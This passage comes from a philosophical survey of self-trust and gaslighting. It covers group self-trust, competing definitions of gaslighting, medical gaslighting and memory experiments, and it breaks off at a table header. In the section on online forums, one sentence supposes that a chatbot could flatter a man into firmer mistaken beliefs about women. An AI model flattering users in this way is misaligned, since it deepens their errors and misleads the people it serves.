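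"Responsible" is also a stronger word than Spear needs. We can say that someone reasoned badly without blaming them, as we do with a grieving man who can't believe that his wife is dead. Abramson, who writes of the victim's "largely blameless complicity", regards suffering from gaslighting as a sign of being human, because everybody needs other people to confirm what is happening to them, especially when it is bad. Abramson's view fits the relational view of self-trust better than the idea that a victim could have held out by reasoning more carefully. It is compatible with Spear's norm as long as the norm is a standard for judging beliefs, not for assigning blame.

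### Grounds for resistance

Spear hopes the norm can also help people resist gaslighting. A woman who knows that threats are not evidence about her mind can set them aside when she asks herself whether it is working, and she can treat them as evidence about the person who makes them. Someone who sincerely thinks a friend is mistaken will normally be willing to look at her evidence. If he answers every piece of it by calling her unstable, she has some reason to trust him less.

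It isn't conclusive. A man whose wife really does have dementia may be exhausted by their tenth argument about the same lost keys and snap that she always does this. And a gaslighter as patient as Gregory reveals little.

For victims of skilful gaslighters, Spear draws on the philosopher Robert Pasnau, who argues that self-trust is valuable in itself, in addition to the value of being rational. If only rationality mattered, Pasnau thinks, people should generally move toward the views of peers who disagree with them. But because self-trust also matters, a person may sometimes give her own view extra weight if it still seems right to her on all the evidence. Paula might then be permitted to keep believing her memory even if the figures are somewhat against her.

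But the same permission is open to everyone. Jones's consultant could use it to ignore a nurse who questions his dose, and someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease could use it to dismiss friends who are telling her the truth. Pasnau doesn't think self-trust outweighs any amount of evidence, but Spear doesn't say how much it does outweigh, and Paula would need to know that at 0.81 to 0.16. Giving extra weight to her own view might let her hold on to it through a few incidents, but she still wouldn't know whether she was right.

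Abramson finds some resistance even in people whom gaslighting has defeated. She argues that the severe depression that often follows is a kind of grief for lost friendships and for the woman's own independent view of things. A woman who grieves for her judgment still has some of it, because she needs it to see that the loss is bad. This is a humane way to understand her depression, but it would be risky to treat the depression as a sign of recovery, because depression also makes people think worse of themselves than the facts warrant.

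Going by the invented figures, it would help Ruth to look for evidence that is more likely on one explanation than on the other. She could check whom her supposed mistakes favour. If her memory were poor, she should sometimes make mistakes against her own interests, such as remembering a promise to Daniel that she never made. If all of the disputed conversations are ones in which he promised something, it looks more as if he denies what it suits him to deny. That isn't proof, because people also tend to misremember in their own favour. Ruth would do better to write down what Daniel agrees to the same evening. The note would show whether her memory had changed since, though not whether she had heard him correctly.

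## Too much self-trust and self-trust in groups: revisions from 2019 on

A notebook will help Ruth only if she keeps it honestly, which means writing in it even on evenings when she would rather not and rereading it even when it might prove her wrong. Her memory can't do this for her. Dormandy argued in 2020 that people who want to know something always depend on themselves in this way, and not just on their faculties. They can therefore trust themselves in the same full sense in which they trust a friend.

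### Trusting oneself as a person

For Dormandy, full trust means relying on someone's care, much as in Baier's account, and also expecting something *of* them, which is different from predicting what they will do. A man waiting for a lift from a disorganised friend can expect punctuality of her without believing that she will be on time.

Dormandy argues from three premises that self-trust has this structure too:

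1. People who want knowledge, or want others to take their knowledge seriously, rely on themselves and not only on their faculties.
2. Their reliance on themselves can include the care and the expectations that turn reliance into trust.
3. Someone who trusts herself in this full sense tends to do better at getting knowledge and recognition than someone who merely relies on herself.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. A person decides which questions to pursue, whose word to check and whether to get glasses. Foley and Zagzebski also need the premise, because both say self-trust doesn't excuse dogmatism as long as people examine their beliefs responsibly, and only a person can do that.

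Premise 2 is also plausible. Someone who lets colleagues talk over her in a meeting may feel that she has let herself down. Tanesini thinks we rely on our faculties rather than trust them, but she agrees that people can feel betrayed by their own lack of willpower. She repeats a story that the poet Giacomo Leopardi, as a young child, asked his tutors to tie him to his chair because he didn't trust himself not to wander off, though he had no doubts about his intellect. The possibility of self-betrayal partly solves the puzzle that Baier's account of trust created, since Ruth could betray herself by leaving a page blank to avoid a row.

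Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Dormandy supports it partly by claiming that trusting someone signals to her that you think she is trustworthy, and that people tend to live up to what others think of them. This works between two people because the trusted person learns something. It is less clear what a person learns from trusting herself, since she presumably already knows her own opinion. She might infer from her conduct that she is trustworthy, but she could observe the same conduct if she merely relied on her own judgment.

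Dormandy also argues that people who care about their own need for knowledge will work harder to get it. One of her examples of mere self-reliance is a child who does as little homework as he can get away with. But he does badly because he doesn't care about the subject. A nurse who has a low opinion of herself, but checks a dose three times because the patient could die, may well make fewer mistakes than a colleague who trusts himself. Dormandy could reply that the nurse does care about her need to know the dose, and so trusts herself. This would save premise 3, but self-trust would then mostly mean caring about the right answer, which a person can do without much regard for herself.

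### Standing among other thinkers

Dormandy treats self-trust as a relationship, but one that the surveyor alone on her island could have. Benjamin Elzinga returns to relations with other people, arguing that intellectual autonomy, or thinking for oneself, requires a sense of being an equal member of the community of people who inquire and inform one another. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, describes this as the view that the confidence and conceptual skill needed for good thinking depend both causally and constitutively on relations with others.

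The woman whose friends secretly humour her feels like an equal, although they don't treat her as one. If autonomy also required being treated as an equal, Elzinga's view would face the same objection as constitutive accounts of self-trust, since Ruth can reason well even when nobody around her will listen.

So the claim about the feeling is easier to defend. It also implies that people with too much self-trust can lack intellectual autonomy. Jones's consultant, who believes that nurses have nothing to teach him, doesn't feel like an equal member of any group, so he would lack intellectual autonomy even though he plainly makes up his own mind. Elzinga's condition seems better suited to thinking *well* for oneself than to simply thinking for oneself.

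Levy would prefer philosophers to stop recommending intellectual autonomy altogether. He imagines a planet whose philosophers count "shouting down" as a virtue. They explain that it means refusing to listen to the right people at the right time, and often calls for respectful listening. They agree with us about when to listen and to whom, but their name for the virtue will encourage people to heckle. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as misleading, because its defenders always have to add that autonomous people rely on others for most of what they know. His evidence that the name does harm is thin. He mentions calls on social media to "do your own research", and says that people usually mock those who make them as hypocrites, but he knows of no systematic research on this.

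He would replace autonomy with "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Battaly. It means thinking with other people and consulting them, while filtering what they say for competence and plausibility. Even the filtering depends on others, because someone who picks an expert by her prizes relies on other people's word that the prizes indicate competence.

Levy calls Elzinga's point worth making but "somewhat orthogonal" to his own, because he is asking how people should conduct themselves and Elzinga is asking what their abilities depend on. The two views are compatible, but I don't think they are independent, because Levy's thinker has to contribute what she knows, and that takes confidence.

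He acknowledges the difficulty that people who think of themselves as thinking with others might be too easily cowed to mention what only they know. He answers that institutions can protect dissent, as peer review does by keeping reviewers anonymous.

Ruth's household has no independent check on what she and Daniel claim. If she adopts the ideal of thinking with others and thinks only with Daniel, she will probably give up her memory of Sunday sooner. Levy can fairly reply that she should consult other people too, but she needs some confidence in her own doubts before she will do so.

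### Four people and a gull

Trusting oneself more is good advice for Ruth but bad advice for the consultant. Tanesini distinguishes one good form of intellectual self-trust, which she calls confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile forms.

Suppose four members of a bird club see the same gull in good light, notice its yellow legs, and report it as a yellow-legged gull. The county recorder, who vets unusual sightings, writes to each of them that it was probably a herring gull, which is much more common and has pink legs. He asks how well they saw it.

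Maya, the confident optimist, describes the legs, admits she isn't sure about the shade of the back, and returns with a camera. Colin, who is arrogant, writes that he has watched gulls for thirty years and doesn't need a lecture. Joan, who is timid, decides she has no eye for gulls and stops sending in records. Peter, who is servile, replies at once that of course it was a herring gull, and tells the rest of the club so.

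If the bird was a yellow-legged gull, Colin is right, but he would have sent the same letter about a herring gull. Only Maya's answer depends on which bird it was. Encouragement might help Joan and Peter, but it would make Colin worse.

Tanesini traces these differences to self-esteem, which psychologists measure by asking people what they think of themselves and by using indirect tests, such as how much someone likes the first letter of her own name. People with secure self-esteem, like Maya, score high on both measures. Colin's self-esteem is defensive, so he rates himself highly but scores low on the indirect test. Joan and Peter have damaged self-esteem, so they rate themselves low but score high on the indirect test. Since they share this pattern, self-esteem can't explain why Joan withdraws while Peter ingratiates himself.

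The research Tanesini cites suggests how people come to misjudge themselves. People with defensive self-esteem like to compare themselves with weak performers, and they sometimes avoid practising so that they can blame a failure on lack of effort. People with damaged self-esteem compare themselves with strong performers and attribute their own successes to luck. In both cases, each distorted assessment affects how the person interprets later evidence.

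This evidence has two weaknesses. The indirect tests correlate poorly with one another, as Tanesini acknowledges, so they may not measure the same thing. The studies also show that secure people persist with hard tasks and try harder after criticism, not that they judge their own abilities accurately. Maya could be secure and hard-working but still wrong about gulls if she had learned from a bad field guide.

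Tanesini also explains arrogance differently from Jones. Jones thought that people in power trust themselves too much because others agree with them too often, whereas Tanesini sees arrogance as a defence against feeling vulnerable. Nurses who challenge the consultant's doses should improve him if he has only had too little correction, but if he is defensive, their challenges may make him angrier and less willing to listen. Abramson's gaslighters, who can't bear the possibility of disagreement, look more like the defensive type.

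### Groups that restore self-trust

People whom others habitually disbelieve may find it hard to become like Maya on their own. El Kassar thinks that groups can help, and that a group can itself have intellectual self-trust. As Jones summarises the argument, people who face disrespect elsewhere can feel valued as inquirers within a group, which sustains their trust in their own minds. Groups can also develop concepts to describe what has happened to their members. When Carmita Wood described her boss's unwanted sexual advances, the women she told came up with the term "sexual harassment".

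Members may also have much less to explain to each other. El Kassar retells how the writer Cassandra Byer Harvin told a white woman in a library that she was writing about raising black sons, and the woman asked how that differed from raising white sons. Another black parent would see at once what was wrong with the question, so Harvin wouldn't have to defend her reaction before she could discuss it.

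Jones adds that membership can improve people's judgment as well as their confidence, because someone who knows that others will believe her tends to take more care over what she asserts. This resembles Dormandy's claim about signals but is more convincing because the trust comes from somebody else.

The philosopher Matthew Congdon asked who trusts whom in such a group. The group might do the trusting, be what its members trust, or both. Jones agrees with him that genuine collective self-trust requires both. But El Kassar originally defined it by what the members believe, do and feel, and by their awareness that the others share these attitudes. Jones objects that this definition could describe a loose collection of people who think well of one another.

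For the group itself to do the trusting, Jones says, it needs views that don't reduce to those of its members, and it must not reject what follows from the views it accepts. Three members of a patients' group can show why this takes more than counting votes:

| | The blood test misses many cases | If it does, doctors should keep investigating after a negative result | Doctors should keep investigating after a negative result |
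|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each woman's views are consistent, but majorities accept two claims and reject a third that follows from them. If the group notices this and accepts the third claim, it holds a view that most of its members reject.

Jones also requires that the group be able to examine its own methods. She describes a university committee on justice for First Nations staff and students. After listening to its First Nations members, the committee concluded that it had given lived experience too little authority and so couldn't trust itself as it was. It then changed its membership and how it reached decisions.

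El Kassar later added that members must recognise one another as members. She still holds that the group's stance is made up of its members' capacities, so she and Jones still partly disagree. For someone like Anna, the disagreement may not matter much, since a support group could help her even if it had no views of its own.

### The forum that agrees

The more serious objection is that bad groups restore confidence too. El Kassar had raised the problem herself, and Jones presses it. Suppose a man who blames women for his loneliness joins an online forum for "incels" (involuntary celibates). The other members endorse his view of women and teach him how to resist evidence against it. He gets the respect and seconding that Anna would get from her support group, and he becomes more confident and more mistaken. A chatbot that flattered him could have the same effect without a group. Knowing that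 the other members trust him may even make him more careful, but only by the forum's standards.

Jones concludes that self-trust protects people against injustice only if it is well calibrated, so she looks for features that make a group reliable. The first is how the group forms its view. If a few gurus decide everything, as in some alternative health communities, the group will do little better than the gurus would alone. It will usually do better if it gives more weight to members with relevant expertise and lets others criticise them. The second is membership. Jones wants diversity among people who have relevant expertise and share the group's commitments. A feminist community should include women of colour, disabled women, trans women and poor women, but it "need not trouble itself with sexist views".

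An outsider can often check how a group forms its view without knowing who is right. She can see whether the moderators delete objections, whether members answer a critic or expel him, and whether the group has ever withdrawn a claim. El Kassar also expects groups with warranted self-trust to allow dissent and have ways of correcting themselves. To apply El Kassar's other tests, which are whether a group's trust leads to true beliefs and whether it rests on lies, the outsider must already know some of the truth.

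Excessive self-trust in a group is easiest to recognize when the group makes predictions. El Kassar describes Querdenken, a movement in Germany and Austria that denied the reality of Covid-19 and stayed confident despite contradictions and failed prophecies. Anyone could see that the prophecies had failed. Claims about what women are really like are harder to check because they seldom predict that something will happen by a particular date.

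Jones's membership condition is harder to apply neutrally. The forum could welcome men of every race, class and country, settle everything by open discussion, and announce that it need not consider feminist views. Its members would then think it met her condition. To explain why the forum is wrong to exclude feminist views and the feminist community is right to exclude sexist ones, one has to say that sexist views are false. They are, and it is legitimate to rely on that, just as geographers may exclude people who think the earth is flat. But the man deciding whether to trust the forum doesn't know that sexist views are false, so the condition can't guide him. Jones accepts that her conditions are fallible, because even a well-run group may start from beliefs that are too far from the truth.

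He could ask the less contentious question of which members are in a position to know. Incels can report their own loneliness but are poorly placed to say what women want. A forum that makes claims about women but doesn't admit them has excluded the people best placed to correct it, and he can see this before he has decided what women want. The same question limits what better groups can claim. Patients with an under-diagnosed illness know their symptoms better than their doctors do, but they may not know the cause. A feminist group that makes claims about men's motives should presumably hear from some men, which Jones's condition allows but doesn't require.

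Ruth faces a version of this problem if she joins an online group for people with manipulative partners. The members will hear only her side, and they may tell her that Daniel is gaslighting her. If they say this to everyone who posts a similar story, their agreement is as uninformative as the nods the consultant gets. She would have more reason to believe them if they sometimes told a newcomer that her partner had probably just forgotten. Either way, they could suggest checks she hadn't thought of.

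## Whether gaslighting needs an intention or a single culprit: the dispute since 2018

Suppose the online group tells Ruth that Daniel is gaslighting her, when she is right about Sunday and he has honestly forgotten. Philosophers disagree about whether the group would be using the word correctly. Abramson and Spear included an aim in their definitions, so on their views Daniel isn't a gaslighter. Many later writers don't require an aim, and some don't require an individual gaslighter. Philosophers also disagree about whether a gaslighter must attack a basic ability, such as memory or eyesight, and whether he has to succeed.

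### Gaslighting someone without meaning to

Merriam-Webster defines gaslighting as a kind of psychological manipulation. Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, objects that we would then have to prove something about a person's intentions before calling him a gaslighter. He prefers to start from the dilemma of the wife in the original play, who can't keep trusting both her husband and her own mind, and would probably lose her marriage if she disbelieved him.

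Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, restates his original definition, on which one person gaslights another about some claim if and only if four conditions hold:

1. He intentionally communicates the claim to her.
2. She knows, and he is in a position to know, that if the claim is true, she has good reason to think she lacks basic competence in some domain.
3. He doesn't believe the claim both correctly and with the justification that knowledge requires, and the same goes for the belief that she lacks that competence.
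4. She gives his word significant weight.

The only intention here is to tell her something. Success isn't required either, so he has gaslit her even if she keeps her belief.

Kirk-Giannini's main argument uses a case from Abramson. A graduate student left her field of philosophy after many small incidents. When she told fellow students that people ignored her because of her gender, they asked for examples and went through them, "demonstrating" that she had misread or overreacted to each one. Philosophers readily call this gaslighting, though the story leaves out the other students' intentions. Kirk-Giannini adds that it still counts as gaslighting if we suppose that they had no wish to undermine her and were just being contrary.

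The first part of this argument is weak. If we hear that a man took an expensive coat from a restaurant and left, we may call him a thief without asking whether he thought the coat was his, because we assume he didn't. The second part avoids this problem by specifying the students' motives, but not everyone will share Kirk-Giannini's verdict. Simply Psychology's *Most Young Adults Recognize Gaslighting But Definitions Still Vary* describes a survey in which over half of the participants chose intention as a necessary feature of gaslighting. People who use a word correctly may still define it badly, but the survey makes an appeal to intuition less persuasive.

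The four conditions also cover many honest people. Daniel meets the third, however sincere he is, because he is wrong about Sunday. He probably meets the second too, since he denies that the conversation took place. If he were right, Ruth would have imagined a whole talk in her own kitchen three days earlier, which would be a good reason to worry about her memory. A careful doctor who makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis of dementia would also count as a gaslighter.

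Kirk-Giannini accepts that people can gaslight without meaning to. He advises us to ask whether we are in a position to know better before we challenge someone's account of her own life. This is good advice, but the doctor followed it. The dilemma suggests a better way to distinguish Daniel from Gregory. If Paula rejects Gregory's word, she has to conclude that her husband is deceiving her, while Ruth can conclude that Daniel forgot and go on trusting him about other things. None of the four conditions requires disbelief to have serious consequences for the listener. Adding that requirement would exclude many honest mistakes without making intention a requirement again.

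### Which abilities a gaslighter has to attack

In *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2024), Hill tests the second condition with variations on the graduate student's case. In one, Paula judges from personal experience that people in her field discriminate against her. Her peers judge from statistical reasoning that they don't, and each side takes the other seriously. If Paula is mistaken, she seems to be gaslighting her peers. Philosophers who think gaslighting requires an intention would reject this result, as would those who think only the more powerful can gaslight the less powerful. Hill suggests Kirk-Giannini could reply that advanced statistics isn't a basic competence, so Paula hasn't given her peers reason to doubt one.

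This reply fails in Hill's next variation, where the peers know Paula is right about the discrimination. They tell her that, as a woman, she can't do the advanced statistics she would need to understand her own examples, though they grant that women have every basic ability. She begins to wonder whether they are right. This seems to be a clear case of gaslighting, but the original definition excludes it.

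Kirk-Giannini conceded this in 2025 and removed the word "basic". He had used it to rule out ordinary disagreements, such as one palaeontologist telling another that her theory of the dinosaurs' extinction is implausible. He now rules these out by requiring a "strong challenge", a claim that would be good evidence of the hearer's incompetence if it were true. Competent palaeontologists can easily be wrong about an extinction, but someone who sees blue when she looks at a large yellow vase in perfect conditions probably has something wrong with her eyes. So the clearest cases of gaslighting usually involve basic abilities, even though the definition no longer requires them.

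He doesn't say exactly what makes a challenge strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person with normal sight would get the vase's colour wrong once in 10,000 times and a person with faulty sight half the time. The mistake is then 5,000 times as likely from the person with faulty sight. Now suppose that a competent statistician gets a hard problem wrong one time in five and an incompetent one four times in five. A single mistake is only four times as likely from the incompetent one, so telling a statistician she has made one is a weak challenge. But six independent mistakes would be 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely, so pointing them out would be nearly as strong a challenge as the one about the vase.

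If one fellow student had claimed that the graduate student was wrong about all of her examples, Kirk-Giannini could call that a strong challenge. But if six students had each dismissed one example, none would have challenged her strongly, so on his account none would have gaslit her, although the effect on her might be the same. Engelhardt (2023), in *Some Reflections on Gaslighting and Language Games*, discusses cases in which several people gaslight someone, and proposes that conversational norms often permit this when a socially subordinate speaker reports systemic injustice. Each of the six students, for example, could truthfully say that he had only suggested another reading of one incident.

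A definition based on competence also tends to omit trust in one's own motives. Barnes (2023), in *Trust, Distrust, and 'Medical Gaslighting'*, summarises Kate Manne's view that gaslighting makes people feel morally or rationally defective for having mental states they are entitled to. For example, a woman's brothers might keep telling her that only a selfish person would be angry with their dying father. She could come to distrust her motives without doubting her memory of what he did.

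### Disputes about which word to use

In *Gaslighting, first- and second-order* (2021), Paul-Mikhail Podosky describes a kind of gaslighting that works through the concepts people use to understand their experience. In first-order gaslighting, two people share a concept but disagree about whether it applies. The speaker's words are apt to make the hearer doubt her ability to interpret things, but not the concept. In second-order gaslighting, they disagree about which concept to use, and the hearer comes to doubt her own concept.

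Suppose a waitress tells her manager that a customer harassed her by putting his hand on her waist. The manager might agree that harassment is serious but insist that the customer was only steadying himself and she is reading too much into it. That would be first-order gaslighting. Or he might accept every detail and tell her that "harassment" is a word for lawyers, and that people here call this being friendly. A notebook like Ruth's wouldn't help her in the second case, because the manager doesn't dispute anything she could have written in it. If she gives up the word, she may not be able to explain, even to herself, why the evening upset her.

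People also argue about concepts innocently, as when an accountant tells a client that what he calls profit is really turnover. According to Barnes, Podosky doesn't require the speaker to intend anything, but he does require the hearer's doubt to be causally linked to systematic epistemic injustice that has left her especially vulnerable to such doubt. This excludes the accountant but includes the manager if, for example, other people have disbelieved the waitress for years and left her prone to doubt herself. Whether he is gaslighting her then depends partly on a history he may know nothing about. He may only be repeating a word that everyone in the restaurant uses, which makes it harder to see him as the culprit.

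### Institutions, societies and governments

Some philosophers think gaslighting does not need an individual culprit. Barnes cites Gaile Pohlhaus's view that practices and definitions can produce gaslighting by keeping attention on the world as dominant groups experience it, so that other people doubt their own experience. In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain (2020) introduced the term "structural gaslighting" for conceptual work that functions to obscure the connection between oppression and the harm it regularly produces. She found examples of it in Miranda Fricker's writing about epistemic injustice.

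A later chapter by Berenstain, in *Structural Gaslighting*, uses an example from Karen and Barbara Fields. The statement that black Southerners "were segregated because of their skin color", which many Americans would find natural, turns segregationists' actions into a trait of the people they segregated. Similarly, people blame black mothers for their children's poor results at school and overlook the funding of schools through property taxes.

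Berenstain claims that structural and interpersonal gaslighting have the same goals, mechanisms and conditions for success. In both, the abuse continues because its targets can't name it and bystanders accept a false account of who is responsible. Ruíz, in *Cultural Gaslighting*, also rejects the idea that gaslighting consists of chance encounters between individuals. She argues that mental abuse of Indigenous women and women of colour in North America is part of a larger pattern that benefits white settlers and their descendants.

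People do explain injustice by blaming its victims, and some victims come to believe them. But the two forms of gaslighting seem to succeed in different ways. Gregory fails unless Paula loses confidence in her own judgment. A white voter who blames black mothers for their children's results has accepted a false explanation, but he may be surer of his judgment than before. A black mother who hears the same explanation might begin to doubt that she can judge what is happening to her children, which would damage her self-trust. But Berenstain's 2020 definition doesn't require anyone to doubt herself.

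Rietdijk (2021), in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting*, stays closer to the interpersonal idea by defining gaslighting as an attempt to undermine someone's self-trust. She argues that three kinds of political rhetoric can do this to many people at once. One is introducing counternarratives. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Kremlin spread several stories, including that the plane had been full of dead bodies, that the real target was Putin's plane, and that a Ukrainian jet had shot down the airliner. So many stories can leave people too confused to tell what is true.

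Politicians can also discredit their critics, which makes it harder to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Brazil's President Bolsonaro fired the head of the agency that tracked deforestation and said its figures were meant to harm the country's reputation. The third kind of rhetoric is to deny plain facts, which may lead some listeners to wonder whether they are wrong themselves. Donald Trump spent five years reviving doubts about where Barack Obama was born, then said that Hillary Clinton had started the controversy and he had finished it.

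Rietdijk's cases are closer to Gregory's than Berenstain's are, because they have identifiable speakers who want power. It is less clear that these cases damage self-trust. Someone who gives up on finding out what happened to the plane may come to distrust the news rather than her own abilities. Rietdijk claims only that these strategies might, in certain circumstances, lead people to distrust some of their own capacities. She doesn't show how often this happens.

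### When a doctor is right to doubt

Barnes worries that people use the word "gaslighting" too freely. She gives the example of her keys, which she regularly believes are in her pocket when she has left them behind. Her husband knows this, so he isn't gaslighting her when he asks whether she *really* has them. She thinks this would be true even if she did have them, because he would still be justified in asking. On her reading, the recent definitions all treat gaslighting as an unjustified imposition of one person's view on another.

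"Medical gaslighting" usually means that doctors dismiss a patient's account of her symptoms. Barnes points out that such an account can include claims about how the patient feels, how serious it is, and what is causing it. Barnes thinks doctors should almost always trust her about how she feels and almost never about the cause, while claims about seriousness involve some of each. Barnes relies on Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone's word involves counting on her sincerity and her competence. A doctor can therefore doubt a patient's competence to identify the cause of her illness, which nobody can feel, without suspecting her of lying.

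Barnes applies this to three memoirs by writers who say they have "chronic Lyme disease", supposedly a bacterial infection that persists after treatment or that doctors missed. Infectious disease experts overwhelmingly reject this explanation. One of the writers, Ross Douthat, describes severe chest pain, and Barnes thinks doctors should have believed him. But Douthat also says he could feel cysts of bacteria bursting inside him, which he could not have known by introspection. All three writers report that antibiotics helped. But in trials on patients who stayed unwell after treatment for Lyme disease, people taking a placebo also improved substantially, and antibiotics did no better. If doctors deferred to patients about causes, they would prescribe more antibiotics and so encourage resistant bacteria, which are most dangerous to people with weakened immune systems.

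The distinction between feelings and causes shows why a doctor was wrong to tell Meghan O'Rourke, another of the writers, that "we're all tired". He implied that she couldn't tell extreme fatigue from the ordinary kind. But even a doctor who is justified in rejecting a patient's theory may damage the patient's self-trust. Douthat writes that his "self-belief was worn away" as doctors told him it was all in his head. Barnes notes that patients often don't feel believed about their suffering unless doctors also accept their explanation of it.

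Recent writing on medicine hasn't settled the definition of gaslighting. The Polyphony's *Whose Body is it Anyway?* (2025) uses "medical gaslighting" for the disorienting effect of being disbelieved and says doctors needn't have abusive intentions. In a dissertation on patients' memoirs, Aburmeileh (2026) also argues that unequal power in clinics can harm patients as knowers, whatever practitioners intend. Noble's *Medical gaslighting* (2026) defines it as something that happens between a healthcare professional and a patient, which seems to leave out harm an institution does without such an encounter.

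### Arguments for a narrower definition

Bagnoli argues that gaslighting aims at domination, and she denies that it is an epistemic or structural wrong. In the film *Gaslight*, Gregory offers Paula evidence and expects her to answer it, as he would in an ordinary argument, but he uses it to convince her that she needs his protection. Paula loses her self-respect, which for Bagnoli means the sense of being entitled to make claims on others as their equal, a sense people can keep even when they doubt a memory.

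Bagnoli argues that social structures alone can't explain this, because gaslighting works through emotional exchanges between particular people. The housemaid Nancy believes Gregory's story and is hostile to Paula, who takes the hostility as further proof that she is inadequate. Bagnoli holds bystanders partly responsible for such effects, but only as supporters of what one person is doing to another. On her account, gaslighting doesn't require a conscious intention, since a gaslighter may convince himself that he is protecting his victim. But the victim must acquiesce, so if Paula had kept her confidence, Gregory would only have tried to gaslight her.

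Bagnoli argues that the wrong isn't epistemic, because Gregory wants to subjugate Paula in every part of her life, not just as someone who knows things. This shows that the wrong isn't *only* epistemic, but Gregory could hardly have dominated her in this way without attacking her memory.

In *On Gaslighting*, Abramson responds to a word that is "suddenly in everyone's vocabulary". She still treats gaslighting as an interaction between people in which the gaslighter aims to make his target incapable of judging for herself, not just to make her feel incapable. getAbstract, a book-summary service, describes her subject as much more specific than what people often mean by the word. An ordinary liar needs his victim to believe something false, and he may be happy for her to trust her own judgment if it leads her to believe him. If we call both men gaslighters, we lose a useful distinction between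 them.

Using the word "gaslighting" loosely could also harm people who have already lived with a gaslighter. Munch-Jurisic argues in *Are you gaslighting me?* that they can come to expect further manipulation and may interpret any challenge to their beliefs as more of it. Friends who call every firm disagreement gaslighting would encourage this. If Ruth took their advice, she might stop listening to the people who could tell her when she was wrong.

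Philibert (2025) reviews the anthology *Gaslighting*, which includes Berenstain's later chapter, and finds little agreement among its contributors about what the word means. She accepts that structural gaslighting is a tenable idea, but thinks adopting it often means losing a clear account of the interpersonal kind. She asks what philosophers want to use the concept for, since explaining injuries is different from assigning moral responsibility. One contributor, Cynthia Stark, compares four standard cases and concludes that they share no single essential feature. That may well be true of how people use the word, but it wouldn't help Ruth's group decide whether to use it about Daniel.

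### A clinic with one box for tiredness

Suppose Nadia has been so exhausted for eight months that she has to sit down to brush her teeth. Her clinic's form has only one box for this, marked "tiredness". She ticks it, and a clerk consults a key that the managers wrote years ago to shorten the waiting list. He posts her a standard letter saying that her tiredness is normal and she doesn't need an appointment. In fact she has an underactive thyroid. After the third such letter, she starts to think she can't tell illness from ordinary tiredness.

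| Account | Is an intention needed? | Is an individual culprit needed? | What comes under attack? | Must the attack succeed? | Has anyone gaslit Nadia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson | An aim, perhaps unconscious | Yes, one or more | Her ability to judge and react at all | No | No |
| Spear | Yes | Yes | Her general trust in her own judgment | No | No |
| Kirk-Giannini | Only to communicate a claim | Yes | A basic competence; any competence since 2025 | No | Only if someone counts as telling her that her tiredness is normal |
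| Podosky | No | A speaker | Her ability to interpret her experience | No, the words need only be apt to cause doubt | Yes, if the letter counts as someone's words and injustice has made her vulnerable |
| Berenstain | No | No | Understanding of what causes the harm | Self-doubt isn't needed | Yes, if the form hides harm that oppression produces |
| Rietdijk | Yes | No, a government can do it | Trust in her own capacity to find the truth | No | No |
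| Bagnoli | An aim to dominate, perhaps unrecognised | Yes | Her standing as an equal | Yes | No |

The managers have never heard of Nadia, and the clerk may not have read the letter, so it is hard to say who told her that her tiredness was normal. If somebody did, Kirk-Giannini's other conditions seem to hold, because the claim is false, she takes the clinic's word seriously, and a person who confused eight months of exhaustion with normal tiredness would be a poor judge of her own body. The single box also resembles Podosky's second-order gaslighting, since she has to describe her exhaustion as tiredness.

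Small differences in the case would change these verdicts. If a doctor read Nadia's own description of her exhaustion and sincerely wrote back that it was normal, Kirk-Giannini could call him a gaslighter, but Abramson couldn't. If he wrote it because she had complained about him and he wanted her to stop trusting her own judgment, Abramson and Spear could call him a gaslighter too.

### Harm without the label

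Nadia's loss of confidence is the same in every row of the table. It is also unjustified on McLeod's theory, because the letters would have been the same whether or not she was ill. We can say that the clinic has harmed her self-trust, and that it should stop, before deciding whether to call this gaslighting. The managers could add a box for severe exhaustion without admitting abuse, and Nadia could complain without proving what anyone wanted. This also draws attention to the form. The Hastings Center's *Ending Medical Gaslighting Requires More than Self-Empowerment* lists headlines promising to help patients spot gaslighting or advocate better for themselves, but Nadia could do both and still receive the same letter if the form did not change.

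If people talked only about harm to self-trust, they would lose two uses of the word "gaslighting". Calling someone's behavior gaslighting accuses that person and warns the victim to stop relying on that person's account of her. It can also help her see many small incidents as parts of a single effort, as Rietdijk hopes it will for citizens who feel confused and powerless. Telling Ruth that something has damaged her self-trust wouldn't have either effect.

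These are good reasons to reserve "gaslighting" for people who aim, consciously or not, to stop someone from trusting herself. Kirk-Giannini could object that victims would then have to prove an aim before anyone listened to them, but that follows only if nobody takes harm to self-trust seriously unless it is called gaslighting.

Daniel's aim also affects what Ruth should do. If he is just forgetful, a shared calendar might solve most of the problem. If he wants her to doubt herself, he can move on to something the calendar doesn't cover, such as whether she was rude to his sister at lunch.

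## What psychology and sociology have found about gaslighting and self-doubt

McLeod, Jones and Spear all imply that Daniel's denials can wear down Ruth's trust in her memory, whatever he is aiming at. Researchers can't test this causal claim directly by picking couples at random and having one partner in each lie to the other for three years. Instead, they have either asked people about relationships they have lived through or run small, harmless experiments on denial. The experiments can show cause, but only for trivial memories and over a few days. Although the interviews concern real abuse, they can't separate the effect of gaslighting from the effects of everything else the abuser did.

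### Telling people that a true memory is false

The experiment closest to Ruth's situation is in *Disowned recollections*, by Mazzoni, Clark and Nash (2014). The researchers filmed 24 young adults copying 28 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table. Two days later the participants watched genuine clips from the session and rated, on separate eight-point scales, how strongly they remembered doing each action and how strongly they believed they had done it. At a third session the researchers falsely told them that the clips of two actions they had performed were fakes, made to plant false memories. Their belief that they had done those two actions fell substantially, but their memory ratings hardly changed.

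People can still remember something clearly after they stop believing it happened. Ruth might remember hearing Daniel agree over the noise of the radio, but conclude that he never did.

An earlier experiment on memories that really were false gives an idea of the size of the effect. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, used doctored video to convince 20 people that they had performed actions they hadn't. About four hours later, they told them which clips were fakes. The average ratings, out of 8, were:

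| | Before the correction | After the correction |
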